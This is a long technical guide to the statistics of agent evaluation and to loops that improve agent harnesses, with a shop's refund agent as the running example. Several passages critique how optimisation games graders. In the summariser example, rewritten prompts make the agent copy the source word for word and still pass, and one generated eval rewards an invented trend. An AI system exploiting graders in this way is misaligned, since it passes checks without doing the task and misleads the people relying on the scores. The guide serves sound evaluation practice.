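The standard error of version A's pass rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 61% to 79%. The team wrote many of its tasks from past failures, so the interval applies to tasks like these and doesn't estimate the share of real customers the agent serves well.

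Running each task ten times gives 1,000 results, but using n = 1,000 in the formula would be wrong, because ten trials of the kettle task don't measure how the agent handles a gift or a lost parcel. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from the agent's inconsistency on each task. More trials reduce only the second part.

In Miller's example, the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 such tasks and one trial each, the standard error is 5.0 points. Ten trials each reduce it to 3.2 points, and more trials cannot bring it below 2.9. Counting the 1,000 trials as separate tasks in the formula (n = 1,000) would give 1.6 points, half the correct figure for ten trials. A team can avoid this mistake by averaging the trials within each task and then calculating the error from the 100 averages, as *Stochasticity in Agentic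 Evaluations* (2025) also recommends.

Tasks can also be too similar to count separately. If the shop turns one complaint about a leaking kettle into five tasks with different wording, the agent will tend to pass or fail all five. Miller recommends treating them as a cluster and adjusting the standard error for the correlation within it. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, this adjustment made the standard error about three times as large.

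### Comparing the versions task by task

If the team treats the scores of A and B as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.3²), or about 6.3 points. The 6-point gain is then smaller than its own standard error. But both versions attempted the same 100 tasks, so the team can compare them on each one:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 66 | 4 |
| A fails | 10 | 20 |

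The change fixed ten tasks and broke four. The other 86 gave the same result both times. Miller recommends calculating the error from these differences between paired results, counting a fix as +1, a breakage as −1 and no change as 0. This gives

√((0.14 − 0.06²)/100) = 3.7 points,

where 0.14 is the share of tasks that flipped and 0.06 is the gain. The error is smaller because a task that is hard for A is usually hard for B too, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. The team gets this extra precision without running any more trials.

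The 95% interval for the gain now runs from about −1 to +13 points, so it still includes zero. An exact sign test, which uses only the 14 flips, gives a similar result. If the change had made no difference, each flip would be like a fair coin toss. Fourteen tosses split 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time (p ≈ 0.18), so by the usual 5% standard, the team hasn't shown that B is better. The calculation assumes that the change did nothing, so the 18% isn't the probability that it did nothing.

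*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends the closely related McNemar's test for paired passes and failures, but warns that the pairing is valid only if both versions received identical tasks. In one of Jarmak's planned experiments, the two versions would have received different copies of a code repository under the same task name. For the shop, a delivery date or memory limit that differed between the two versions' tasks would cause the same problem.

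Teams that don't have results for each task, for example when they compare published scores, can estimate the paired error from the standard error of one model's own score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the two are usually about the same size. For the shop, this estimate would be 4.6 points. The actual paired error is somewhat lower, at 3.7 points, as one might expect when B is only a small edit of A.

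### How many tasks would settle it?

The number of tasks a team needs depends on the gain it wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (flip rate − gain²) / gain²

when each task has one trial. With a flip rate of 14% and a gain of 6 points, n is about 300. If the fixes and breakages kept the same proportions, 300 tasks would produce 30 and 12, and the sign test would give p < 0.01. Without the pairing, the team would need about 860 tasks. A 3-point gain with the same flip rate would take about 1,200 tasks even with pairing.

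With 100 tasks, the shop had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true 6-point gain. The gains it did detect would also tend to be exaggerated. The standard error is 3.7 points, so a measured gain has to exceed about 7 points to count as significant, and a true gain of 6 can reach that only if chance inflates the measurement. Jarmak therefore advises choosing the smallest gain that would change the decision before running anything. If the eval is too small to detect that gain, the team should enlarge the eval or accept in advance that the result may be inconclusive.

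Early on, when changes have large effects, a small suite can still show whether a change helped. Suppose the first version of the agent passes 5 of 20 tasks and the second passes 15, with 11 fixes and one breakage. The sign test gives p ≈ 0.006. With no breakages, six fixes are enough to bring p below 0.05 (p ≈ 0.03), whether the suite has 20 tasks or 2,000. The shop's first round of changes, with eight fixes and two breakages in 50 tasks, gave weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.11).

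Adding tasks can't make up for testing a model in a harness the team won't use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 trials from 22 benchmarks and measured how well each ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, scored at least 0.94. Rankings of the models alone, which have to hold across harnesses, scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most 0.10. When the shop compares replacement models, it should test them in its own harness, because a leaderboard that used another harness may rank them differently.

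### Real flips and random ones

Some of the 14 flips would have happened without any change to the agent. If 20 of the 100 tasks pass half the time and the other 80 always give the same result, two runs of version A will differ on ten tasks on average. The team can check this before testing B by running A twice and counting the flips.

Jarmak reports that one configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, mostly because it led by 0.300 on one of them. After three more runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was exactly zero. The earlier gap on that task came from one unusually bad run of the other configuration.

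The shop's team can rerun the 14 flipped tasks ten times with each version. Three of them might come out like this:

| Task | A passes | B passes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misremembers the delivery date | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | A real fix |
| Refund for one item in an order | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Random variation |
| Refund for a gift | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Probably a real breakage |

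For the gift task alone, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the team is checking 14 tasks, so one such gap would not be very surprising, and somebody should read the traces before blaming the new instructions. The team should also leave the original results out of these counts, because it used those results to pick the tasks.

These reruns help the team diagnose individual tasks, but they don't give a new estimate of the overall gain, because some of the 86 tasks that didn't flip may also have become more or less reliable. To measure the gain more precisely, the team has to rerun all 100 tasks.

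How much extra trials help depends on where the noise comes from. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 tasks, going from one trial to ten reduced the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang found that inconsistency between trials usually contributes more to the paired error than the choice of tasks. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from inconsistency, so averaging many trials was very effective. The shop can expect a similar benefit when it compares two close versions of the same agent.

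Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times a team needs to run the whole benchmark on each agent to detect a gain. At the typical noise level they measured, a 2-point gain takes nine runs and a 1-point gain takes 36. These figures account only for noise between runs on a fixed set of 500 tasks, so they don't show whether the gain would carry over to new tasks. An eval with 100 tasks would have more than twice as much noise between runs.

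### A release rule

Continuous integration can use these measurements to decide automatically whether to accept a change. DEV Community's *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI* (2026) describes a simple version using Google's Agents CLI, a command-line tool for building and testing agents. A team sets the lowest acceptable mean score for each metric. If a proposed change scores lower, the tool reports a failure and the continuous integration server blocks the change.

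A minimum mean score is easy to set up, but it can hide a serious failure. If 49 tasks score 5 out of 5 and the task with an impostor scores 1, the mean is 4.92. The shop needs several limits, and it should choose them before it sees any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives the same advice for banks and similar firms, and keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. The shop's rule could look like this:

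| Check | Limit | If the new version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite, 50 tasks with 3 trials each | At least 143 of 150 trials pass | Block the release |
| Each regression task | At most 1 failure in 3 trials | Read the traces and run 10 more trials |
| Tasks that must never fail | No failures | Block the release, whatever the other scores |
| Capability eval, compared with the old version | The 95% interval excludes a loss of more than 2 points | Run more trials, up to a fixed budget |
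| Cost and speed | At most 30 cents per conversation on average, and 95% of replies within 20 seconds | Block the release unless the gain is worth the cost |

The limit of 143 allows for some chance failures. If the agent passes each regression task 98% of the time, the rule will wrongly block about one release in 100. If the pass rate falls to 93%, the rule will catch the decline about 83% of the time. But if one task breaks completely and the others stay at 98%, the team should expect only about six failures in 150 trials, and the release will usually go through, so the shop also needs a limit for each task. At a 98% pass rate, the per-task limit raises a false alarm in about 6% of runs, so it should lead to more trials instead of an immediate block. AgentDevel, a system for improving agents that the next section describes, also bases its release gate on individual flips.

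Some failures, such as refunding an impostor, are too serious to average with the rest. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. Since an eval with no failures can't rule out rare ones, the shop should also enforce the identity check in code.

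The team can record cost and speed in the same runs. Suppose version A costs 20 cents per conversation and version B costs 30. Over 100 conversations, B costs $10 more and, if the gain is real, handles six more correctly, or $1.67 per additional success. If sorting out a failed conversation takes $5 worth of a person's time, B is worth the extra money. If B's advantage is only luck, the shop pays the extra $10 for nothing. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), on choosing software-engineering agents within a budget, checks whether the chosen agent is actually affordable and whether its accuracy can be distinguished from that of the best affordable rival. If the shop can't distinguish its two versions by accuracy, it may as well take the cheaper one.

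### When the result is unclear

A gate that can only pass or fail an agent forces a decision even when the evidence is too weak. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its pass rate lies at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Suppose the shop requires 85% on a task and the agent passes 45 of 50 trials, or 90%. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. At the same 90% pass rate, the agent would need about 200 trials to pass.

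The right response to an inconclusive result depends on why the shop wants the change. If B costs more or makes the instructions harder to maintain, the shop should keep A until it has good evidence of a gain. If the provider is retiring A's model, the shop only needs to know that B isn't noticeably worse. The same 6-point result can be enough to show that, since its interval excludes a loss of more than about one point. B would meet the capability limit in the table even though the team can't show that it's better than A. Somebody still has to read the four breakages, because one wrongly paid $90 refund could matter more than several fixes to the agent's tone.

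The team also has to decide in advance when to stop running trials. If it keeps adding trials and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will declare many useless changes successful. Testing many versions and keeping the best creates a similar problem, which a later section covers. Comparing many agents at once also requires a stricter significance threshold. *evalci* (2026), which presents a free software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

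A sequential test lets the team check the results after every trial without inflating the error rate. The team keeps a running score of how much better the results fit an unacceptable pass rate than an acceptable one, and stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. Suppose 90% is acceptable and 80% is not, with a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 100. In Bhardwaj's worked example, the sequential test averages 52 trials for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, but the paper's formulas give about 54 for each, which would still save nearly half the trials.

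These calculations don't cover errors that affect a whole run, such as a lenient grader or the infrastructure noise described earlier. Running both versions at the same time on the same machines removes some of these errors from the comparison.

### The price of certainty

At the shop's assumed price of 50 cents a trial, the options cost:

| Run | Trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check of 20 tasks after an edit | 20 | $10 |
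| Regression suite, 50 tasks with 3 trials each | 150 | $75 |
| A against B, 100 tasks with 1 trial each | 200 | $100 |
| A against B, 300 tasks with 1 trial each | 600 | $300 |
| A against B, 100 tasks with 10 trials each | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| A against B, 1,200 tasks with 1 trial each | 2,400 | $1,200 |

Running about 300 tasks once each, for $300, could detect a 6-point gain about as well as running about 100 tasks ten times each, for $1,000. This assumes that ten of the 14 flips are the kind that appear when the same version runs twice. The larger suite is much cheaper to run, but somebody has to write 200 more tasks, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each. For a single decision, the shop should pay for the repeated trials. If it expects to make dozens of comparisons, the new tasks will pay for themselves, and they will also cover more kinds of request.

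The cost of a trial varies widely between agents. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent costs $5 to $15 a trial, so a full regression check with 50 scenarios and 100 trials of each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments used much simpler agents, and 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

A team can save money by skipping tasks that do little to distinguish agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) ran new agents only on tasks that earlier agents had passed 30% to 70% of the time. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of the agents. Ndzomga found random subsets less reliable, but *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* cites other research in which simple random sampling did well, especially for new systems.

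The shop could use this filter to compare new versions quickly on its capability tasks. The filter wouldn't suit the regression suite, because the agent passes nearly all of those tasks and the filter would remove them. The shop also can't treat the filtered score as an overall pass rate, since Ndzomga found that subsets predict rankings much better than absolute scores.

The team can also reuse A's results when it tests several new versions, which nearly halves the cost of each comparison. It has to rerun A's trials if anything else has changed since, including the provider's model.

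## How do results become changes to instructions, tools and code?

Error analysis shows a team which failures to fix first, but the team must still find each failure's cause before choosing a change.

Teams that do this work by hand go in short rounds. They pick one failure type, read its traces side by side, guess a cause, change one thing and run the tasks again. Anthropic's *Eval-driven agent development* (2026), a conference workshop, teaches the routine with ten test cases and an agent that works only some of the time. *A practical guide to hill climbing*, by the coding-agent maker Cline, starts with a run of the agent's current version on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to get a baseline score.

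The shop has already traced its late refunds to a missing delivery date, so it turns to the five wrong amounts. In all five traces, the agent asked for a refund of the order total. The order-lookup tool lists that total first, under the name "amount", and puts the item prices further down. The team guesses that the agent takes the first number it finds. If so, renaming the field "order_total" should fix refunds for part of an order and leave refunds for whole orders unchanged.

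Suppose the team runs each of the five tasks ten times before the change and ten times after it. Passes rise from 31 of 50 trials to 47, while the whole-order tasks score the same as before, which supports the guess. If passes had stayed near 31, the team should have undone the change, because otherwise the harness fills up with edits that nobody can justify. If the team had also rewritten the refund instructions in the same round, it wouldn't know which edit had helped.

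### One symptom, four repairs

The field name is only one possible cause of an $82 refund for a $64 kettle. Here are four others, each with a different repair:

| What the team finds | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover customers who keep part of an order | The instructions: "Refund only the items the customer reports as faulty" |
| The refund tool's description asks for "the order amount" | The tool description: ask for the total price of the faulty items, with an example |
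| The instructions and descriptions are clear, but the agent still gets the amount wrong in one trial in 20 | The code: the agent names the items, and the tool calculates the refund |
| The simulated customer asked to return the mugs too | The task: correct the customer's instructions and leave the agent alone |

In the third case, the agent already has the rule, so enforcing it in code will probably work better than repeating it in capital letters. But a tool that calculates every refund from item prices can no longer refund half the price of a scratched kettle, and the shop has to decide whether it wants that option.

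*Agent Harness Engineering* pairs coding agents' failures with repairs. If the agent didn't know a convention, the engineer writes it down. If it ran a destructive command, the engineer adds code that blocks such commands. An agent that gets lost in a 40-step task may need one part that plans and another that carries out the plan. If an agent keeps declaring broken code finished, an automatic check can send the errors back to it.

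A trace often shows where an agent went wrong but not which fix to make. NVIDIA describes a test in which its Nemotron 3 Ultra model had to report the last line of a long file. The model called the file-reading tool once, received only the first part of the file, and then answered "x" instead of "opal-fox-91". An engineer could tell the model to keep reading, make the tool indicate when more text remains, or let the tool read from the end.

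Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reports that such repairs raised the score of LangChain's coding agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. Several agents read the traces in parallel, another combined their findings, and the team then made targeted changes. In the most common failure, the coding agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided that it looked fine and stopped. The team told it to run tests and compare the results with the task, and added code that intercepts the agent before it finishes and reminds it to make these checks. In some traces the agent had tried ten or more small variations of the same broken approach, so the team also added code that counts the edits to each file and, after many edits, suggests reconsidering the approach.

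More reasoning sometimes lowered the agent's score. The agent scored 63.6% at the model's second-highest reasoning setting, but 53.9% when it used the highest setting throughout, because it kept running out of time.

LangChain tuned and scored the agent on the same 89 tasks, so some of the 13.7-point gain may not carry over to other work. For example, the team added warnings about the time remaining, which help because the benchmark has strict time limits. Trivedy points out that real coding work usually doesn't have them.

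### OpenAI's improvement loop

OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) turns these steps into a program in which models do most of the diagnosis. The agent in the example is a financial analyst that answers an investor's questions about a fictional company, using 24 files that sometimes contradict each other. The board's presentation gives annual recurring revenue as $43.0 million, for instance, while the finance department's records give $36.9 million. The loop has six steps:

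1. The agent answers five questions, and the software records the traces.
2. A reviewer comments on each trace. The example uses prewritten comments in place of a real finance expert's, and a model adds its own observations.
3. A model turns the traces and comments into five evals, each of which can combine simple text checks with a rubric for an LLM judge.
4. Promptfoo runs the evals.
5. HALO, a software package for analysing traces, reads all of this along with the current harness and writes a ranked list of changes. Each entry includes the evidence, the effort required and a way to check the result.
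6. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives the list as a file and makes the changes.

A run takes about 20 minutes, not counting Codex's work. People can review the traces, the evals, the code changes and the release, or the company can let the loop run by itself. OpenAI says teams commonly start with a developer approving each change and automate more as they come to trust the evals.

The instructions to HALO may be the most reusable part. They require it to sort each problem into one of three kinds: a requirement missing from the harness, a requirement in the harness that the agent doesn't reliably follow, or a defect in the software. For the shop, these would be the missing rule about partial orders, the clear rule that the agent breaks in one trial in 20, and the lookup tool that returns no delivery date.

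The example is weak evidence. All five evals passed at once, which is unsurprising because a model had written them after reading the answers they graded. The example also stops before Codex changes anything, so it can't show whether the loop improves the agent. HALO's top recommendation was to store established facts about the company, such as which revenue figure to trust, in the harness. That would partly give the agent the answers, and the facts would be useless for the next company.

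In OpenAI's example, an error in the human feedback also carried over into a generated eval. One of the prewritten comments is an instruction to mention the company's "rising burn", meaning that it is using up its cash faster and faster. The files contain only one figure, $2.9 million a month, with no sign of an increase. The generated eval nevertheless describes the burn as "material/rising", so an agent that invented the trend would fit this description better than one that kept to the evidence. OpenAI advises people to check generated evals for accuracy before adding them to a permanent suite.

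### A summariser that may not summarise

An earlier OpenAI example, *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), skips most of the diagnosis and goes straight from a failed grade to a new prompt. It starts with an agent that summarises sections of a technical document about a drug. Four graders score each summary. Three check whether it keeps the exact chemical names, whether it is about 100 words long, and how similar its text is to the source. The fourth, an LLM judge, assesses whether it preserves the important facts. A summary passes if at least three graders pass it or its average score is at least 0.85.

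When a summary fails, a second model receives the current prompt, the section, the summary and the graders' feedback, and writes a new prompt. The loop allows three attempts per section and keeps every version, so the team can go back to an earlier one.

In the published log, the loop works through five sections and rewrites the prompt five times. Under the final prompt, the summariser must not "paraphrase, summarize, interpret" anything and must produce text identical to the source in content and structure. Three of the four graders give higher scores for keeping the source's content, and the agent can pass without satisfying the fourth, which measures length. On the last section, the scores total exactly 3 out of 4, which a long section copied word for word would probably get. The graders are only part of the cause, because the second model also had standing instructions to demand summaries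 "without paraphrasing or omission".

The pass rule can also fail a prompt with a higher average score than one it passes. On the first section, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed, while a later one averaged 0.762 and passed because more of its grader scores were above their individual thresholds. The final prompt averaged 0.802 over three other sections. Kwatra and colleagues conclude that the loop worked, but they never compare the first and last prompts on the same text. They also warn that optimisation sometimes fails and depends on the quality of the graders.

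This loop can edit only the prompt. If the shop used it on the $82 refunds, the loop would probably keep adding instructions about amounts, even if the real fault was a field name. The May 2026 loop can recommend changes to tools and code, after first looking for patterns across all the traces. Kwatra and colleagues also include a version that uses GEPA, a more elaborate prompt optimiser, which a later section compares with fine-tuning.

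### AgentDevel

Neither OpenAI example has a strict test for whether to keep a change. Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, builds the whole process around one and treats each new version of an agent as a software release. A round goes as follows:

1. **Run.** The current agent attempts a set of development tasks. The system records the traces and grades the results with code where it can.
2. **Describe.** An LLM critic receives the grading criteria, the trace and any result from the code graders. It doesn't receive the agent's instructions, code or tool definitions. It returns a verdict, a label for the symptom, such as "wrong order of actions", and a short description. It may not guess at causes or suggest repairs. Where a code grader exists, its verdict overrides the critic's.
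3. **Diagnose.** A coding agent writes and runs scripts that count the symptoms, look for patterns in the traces that go with them, and pick out examples.
4. **Propose.** The system produces a single release candidate, which can change the instructions, code and tools together. A note lists the symptoms it should fix.
5. **Gate.** The candidate attempts the same tasks, and the system lists every flip. It then accepts the candidate as the new version or discards it.

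Zhang compares the critic to a factory inspector who reports visible defects without theorising about the machinery. In the shop example, a critic that knew the agent had been told to check delivery dates might assume the agent had done so, while a critic that had only the trace would have to find the check there.

The scripts make the diagnosis easier to audit, because anyone can rerun them and check the counts. For example, a script can show that eight of the nine late refunds came after a lookup that returned no date. Without a script, a model that reads 60 traces may give only a rough summary, such as that late refunds "often" follow a vague answer from the customer. The coding agent rewrites the scripts each round, using the previous ones as a guide.

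For the gate, Zhang defines the regression rate as

regression rate = tasks that flip from pass to fail / tasks that the old version passed.

A candidate passes the gate if it produces many fixes, mostly for the symptoms in its note, and few regressions. Zhang sets no universal thresholds. The process stops when fixes become rare, regressions keep rising or the gate rejects several candidates. The agent then attempts the held-out tasks for the first and only time.

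On StableToolBench, a benchmark for using software tools, the gate accepted eight of 11 candidates. The first candidate fixed 38 tasks and broke four, and became the new version. The third fixed 42, more than any other, but broke 28. The gate rejected it, although a rule based only on the average score would have accepted it for its net gain of 14 tasks.

Zhang ran the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks:

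| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After | Outside result that Zhang cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Fixing software bugs | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 15.0% | 30.0% | 33.2% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 17.0% | 35.5% | 36.7% |
| StableToolBench | Using software tools | 54.0% | 73.5% | 70.2% |

The scores roughly doubled on three of the four. To find out which parts mattered, Zhang removed them one at a time on WebArena:

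| Version | Held-out score | Development score | Fixes | Regressions | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 34.2% | 78.5% | 214 | 18 | 3.1% |
| No gate | 35.0% | 81.0% | 230 | 95 | 14.8% |
| No diagnostic scripts | 31.8% | 74.0% | 150 | 22 | 3.9% |
| Critic knows the agent's design | 32.5% | 83.5% | 205 | 40 | 6.7% |

Without the gate, the agent scored 0.8 points higher on the held-out tasks. That difference is probably noise, since the full system's WebArena score differs by 1.3 points between this comparison (34.2%) and the main results (35.5%). The gate's benefit is the lower regression rate. A shop might well accept a slightly lower average in return, because customers and staff notice when a request that worked last week stops working. But Zhang counts regressions on the development tasks, which the gate also uses to reject candidates, so a lower rate there is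 almost guaranteed. The comparison doesn't show whether the gate also prevents regressions on new tasks.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper has one author, and its outside results come from earlier publications that used different models and budgets. The starting scores are also very low. Sonnet 4.5 solves far more than 15% of SWE-bench Verified in an ordinary coding harness, so the doubling may mostly show that the system can repair a poor harness. The full system also scored 44 points higher on WebArena's development tasks than on the held-out ones, which suggests that many of its fixes worked only on the development tasks.

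On StableToolBench, the agent already passed roughly 700 tasks, and each accepted candidate broke between two and five of them. That is surprisingly few, because an unchanged agent that passed each of those tasks 98% of the time would fail about 14 on a rerun. The benchmark was designed to give reproducible results, which may explain part of the difference. If the shop borrows the gate, it should rerun the tasks whose results flipped before accepting or rejecting a candidate.

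### Searching over whole harnesses

AgentDevel develops one candidate at a time. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) instead let a coding agent write dozens of complete harnesses and keep the best. The coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, works in a folder that holds the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate. It chooses which files to read and writes a new harness. The system then tests the harness and adds the results to the folder. In the most demanding experiment, the agent read a median of 82 files per round.

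A typical search takes a few hours and tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. One test can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can read at once, so the coding agent searches the files for what it needs. On the text-classification tasks used for the search, the median harness scored 50.0% when the coding agent had full access to these records, 34.6% when it received only code and scores, and 34.9% when it also received summaries written by a model.

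Changing two things at once also caused problems in one search. Two early candidates combined code repairs with new prompt wording, and both did worse than the starting point. The coding agent identified the wording as the likely cause, tested the code repairs separately, and later switched to a safer addition that produced the best candidate of the search.

The gains varied between tasks:

| Tasks | Separate from the search? | Comparison | Best harness found |
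|---|---|---|---|
| Three text-classification datasets | Yes | 40.9%, best earlier harness | 48.6% |
| Nine other classification datasets | Yes | 70.2%, same earlier harness | 73.1% |
| 200 olympiad-level maths problems | Yes | 37.5%, standard keyword search for similar problems | 38.8% |
| TerminalBench-2 with Opus 4.6 | No | 74.7%, a starting harness | 76.4% |
| TerminalBench-2 with Haiku 4.5 | No | 33.7%, the same starting harness | 37.6% |

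Most of the gain on the first three datasets came from one where the task is to name the criminal charges in a legal case. The score on that dataset rose from 29% to 45%, while the score on a chemistry dataset fell from 16% to 14%. The maths result is an average over five models, four of which weren't used in the search, so that harness wasn't fitted to just one model. On TerminalBench-2, the researchers searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and they checked the harnesses for text copied from particular tasks, but the result doesn't measure performance on new tasks.

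LangChain published a similar recipe with more human involvement. In *Better Harness* (2026), Trivedy calls evals the training data of harness engineering. The team labels each eval by the behaviour it tests, splits each category into an optimisation set and a held-out set, and measures the current agent on both. An agent then reads the traces and proposes one targeted change at a time. If a change helps overall but breaks something, the agent tries to fix that in the next round. People review the results and often find instructions that fit only the optimisation tasks and waste tokens.

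Many of the discoveries with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 were plain sentences such as "Do not ask for details the user already supplied." Trivedy reports that the related tasks became more reliable but gives no held-out scores. Tools for this kind of search are becoming common. Husain notes in *Claude's new auto eval tool* that a plugin for Claude Code now has one command for building an eval and another, "hill-climb", for improving an application.

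### Does an automatic search beat simply trying again?

Searching for a better harness means running the agent many times, and extra attempts can raise a score even if the harness stays the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared harness search with repeated attempts using the original harness, allowing both the same number of attempts per task. It tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using a search method called AHE that revises a harness over several rounds. Without access to the benchmark's tests, the models solved an average of 68.2% of tasks in a single attempt with the original harness. Making five independent attempts and choosing the best raised that to 72.3%. The harness produced by the search scored 67.4%.

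Another experiment tested whether the search helped on new tasks. It used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

This seriously challenges the optimistic results, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points. The search also had only five rounds, and the study didn't run Meta-Harness itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a model with a command line and a short prompt can already solve most of the tasks it is capable of solving.

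Harness changes helped much more in unfamiliar games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its own memory, tools and instructions during play. One of the tools it wrote compares successive frames. But the model adapted the harness to each game separately, so the result doesn't show that a search can find one harness for many tasks.

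Other researchers now design their studies to account for performance on new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 tasks for the search and 450 for the test. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks. It draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for all of them.

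In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined what kind of improvement Meta-Harness produces. On the legal dataset, its search mostly made a small model succeed more often at tasks it could already do. The model's success rate at the first attempt rose by 25 points, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by only three points. With the original harness, the model solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and seven others.

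That is close to ideal for the shop, which needs the agent to handle refunds reliably on the first attempt, though it will disappoint researchers who want agents to gain new abilities.

A better harness can also let the model do tasks it couldn't do before by giving it information it lacked, such as the delivery date in the shop example. One question in the study required the agent to find the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used the question as its second search query and never found the right page in 128 trials. The new harness searched for the name it had found in the first search and answered correctly in 122 of 128 trials.

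On hard tasks, a stronger model helped more than an optimised harness. With an optimised harness, Qwen3-8B matched or beat the larger Qwen3-32B on easy questions but never overtook it on hard ones. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared harness changes with a higher reasoning setting in a test of agents that operate everyday apps. If the shop's remaining failures involve orders with several parcels, discounts and partial returns, it should try a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting before it pays for a search.

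At 50 cents a trial, testing 60 harnesses once on the shop's 50 development tasks would cost $1,500, plus the coding agent's own work. The best of 60 noisy scores will also overstate how good that harness is, and the 20 held-out tasks could confirm only a large gain. Trying each request five times would avoid the search but multiply the cost of every conversation, and the agent would have to compare its proposed refunds before issuing one. The shop would do better to fix the causes of failure its traces already show, such as the missing date and the misleading field name, and consider a search once those fixes stop helping.

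## How do eval results become training signal for the model?

Besides changing instructions, tools and code, the shop can use its graded traces to change the model's weights. It can train the model to imitate traces that passed, train it on pairs of better and worse traces, or have it attempt tasks and use the grader's scores as rewards. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists all three methods for customers of a fine-tuning service that the company is now winding down.

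*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model to do mathematics, describes these methods with a single scheme. In each method, training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the model wrote in a trace, in proportion to a coefficient. The methods differ mainly in where the traces come from and how the coefficient is calculated.

| Method | Source of the traces | Coefficient | What the eval must supply |
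|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | People, a stronger model, or the model itself | 1 for each trace that passes, 0 for the rest | Complete traces that really did pass |
| Preference learning | Usually earlier trials by the same model | Positive for the better action, negative for the worse | Two actions from the same point in a task, and a reliable verdict on which is better |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's latest version, during training | The trial's score compared with other trials of the same task | Many tasks, an environment that resets, and an automatic grader |

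With any of these methods, the team needs a held-out set. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of retail support agents on τ²-bench, trains on 80 tasks and keeps another 34 for evaluation.

### Imitating traces that passed

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a trace up to the point where the agent acts, and training raises the probability of what the agent did next. For the kettle task, the model would learn to ask the customer a question after looking up the order, and to issue a $64 refund after the customer says "yes".

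The grader filters the traces used for training, so passing a bad trace is much worse than rejecting a good one. The team loses only one example when the grader rejects a good trace, but passing a trace with a mistaken $82 refund trains the model to make that mistake.

In *CoVe* (2026), Chen, Gong and colleagues at Huawei describe such a filter, which they built for airline and retail support agents. Their system first picks a set of requirements from an invented database, such as cancelling one particular order. It then replaces the order number with a description a customer might give, such as two of the items in the order, after checking that the description fits only one of that customer's orders. One language model plays the customer and reveals the requirements gradually, while a large model plays the agent. Finally, code checks whether the agent's tool calls met every requirement and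 did nothing extra. The system keeps only traces with a perfect score.

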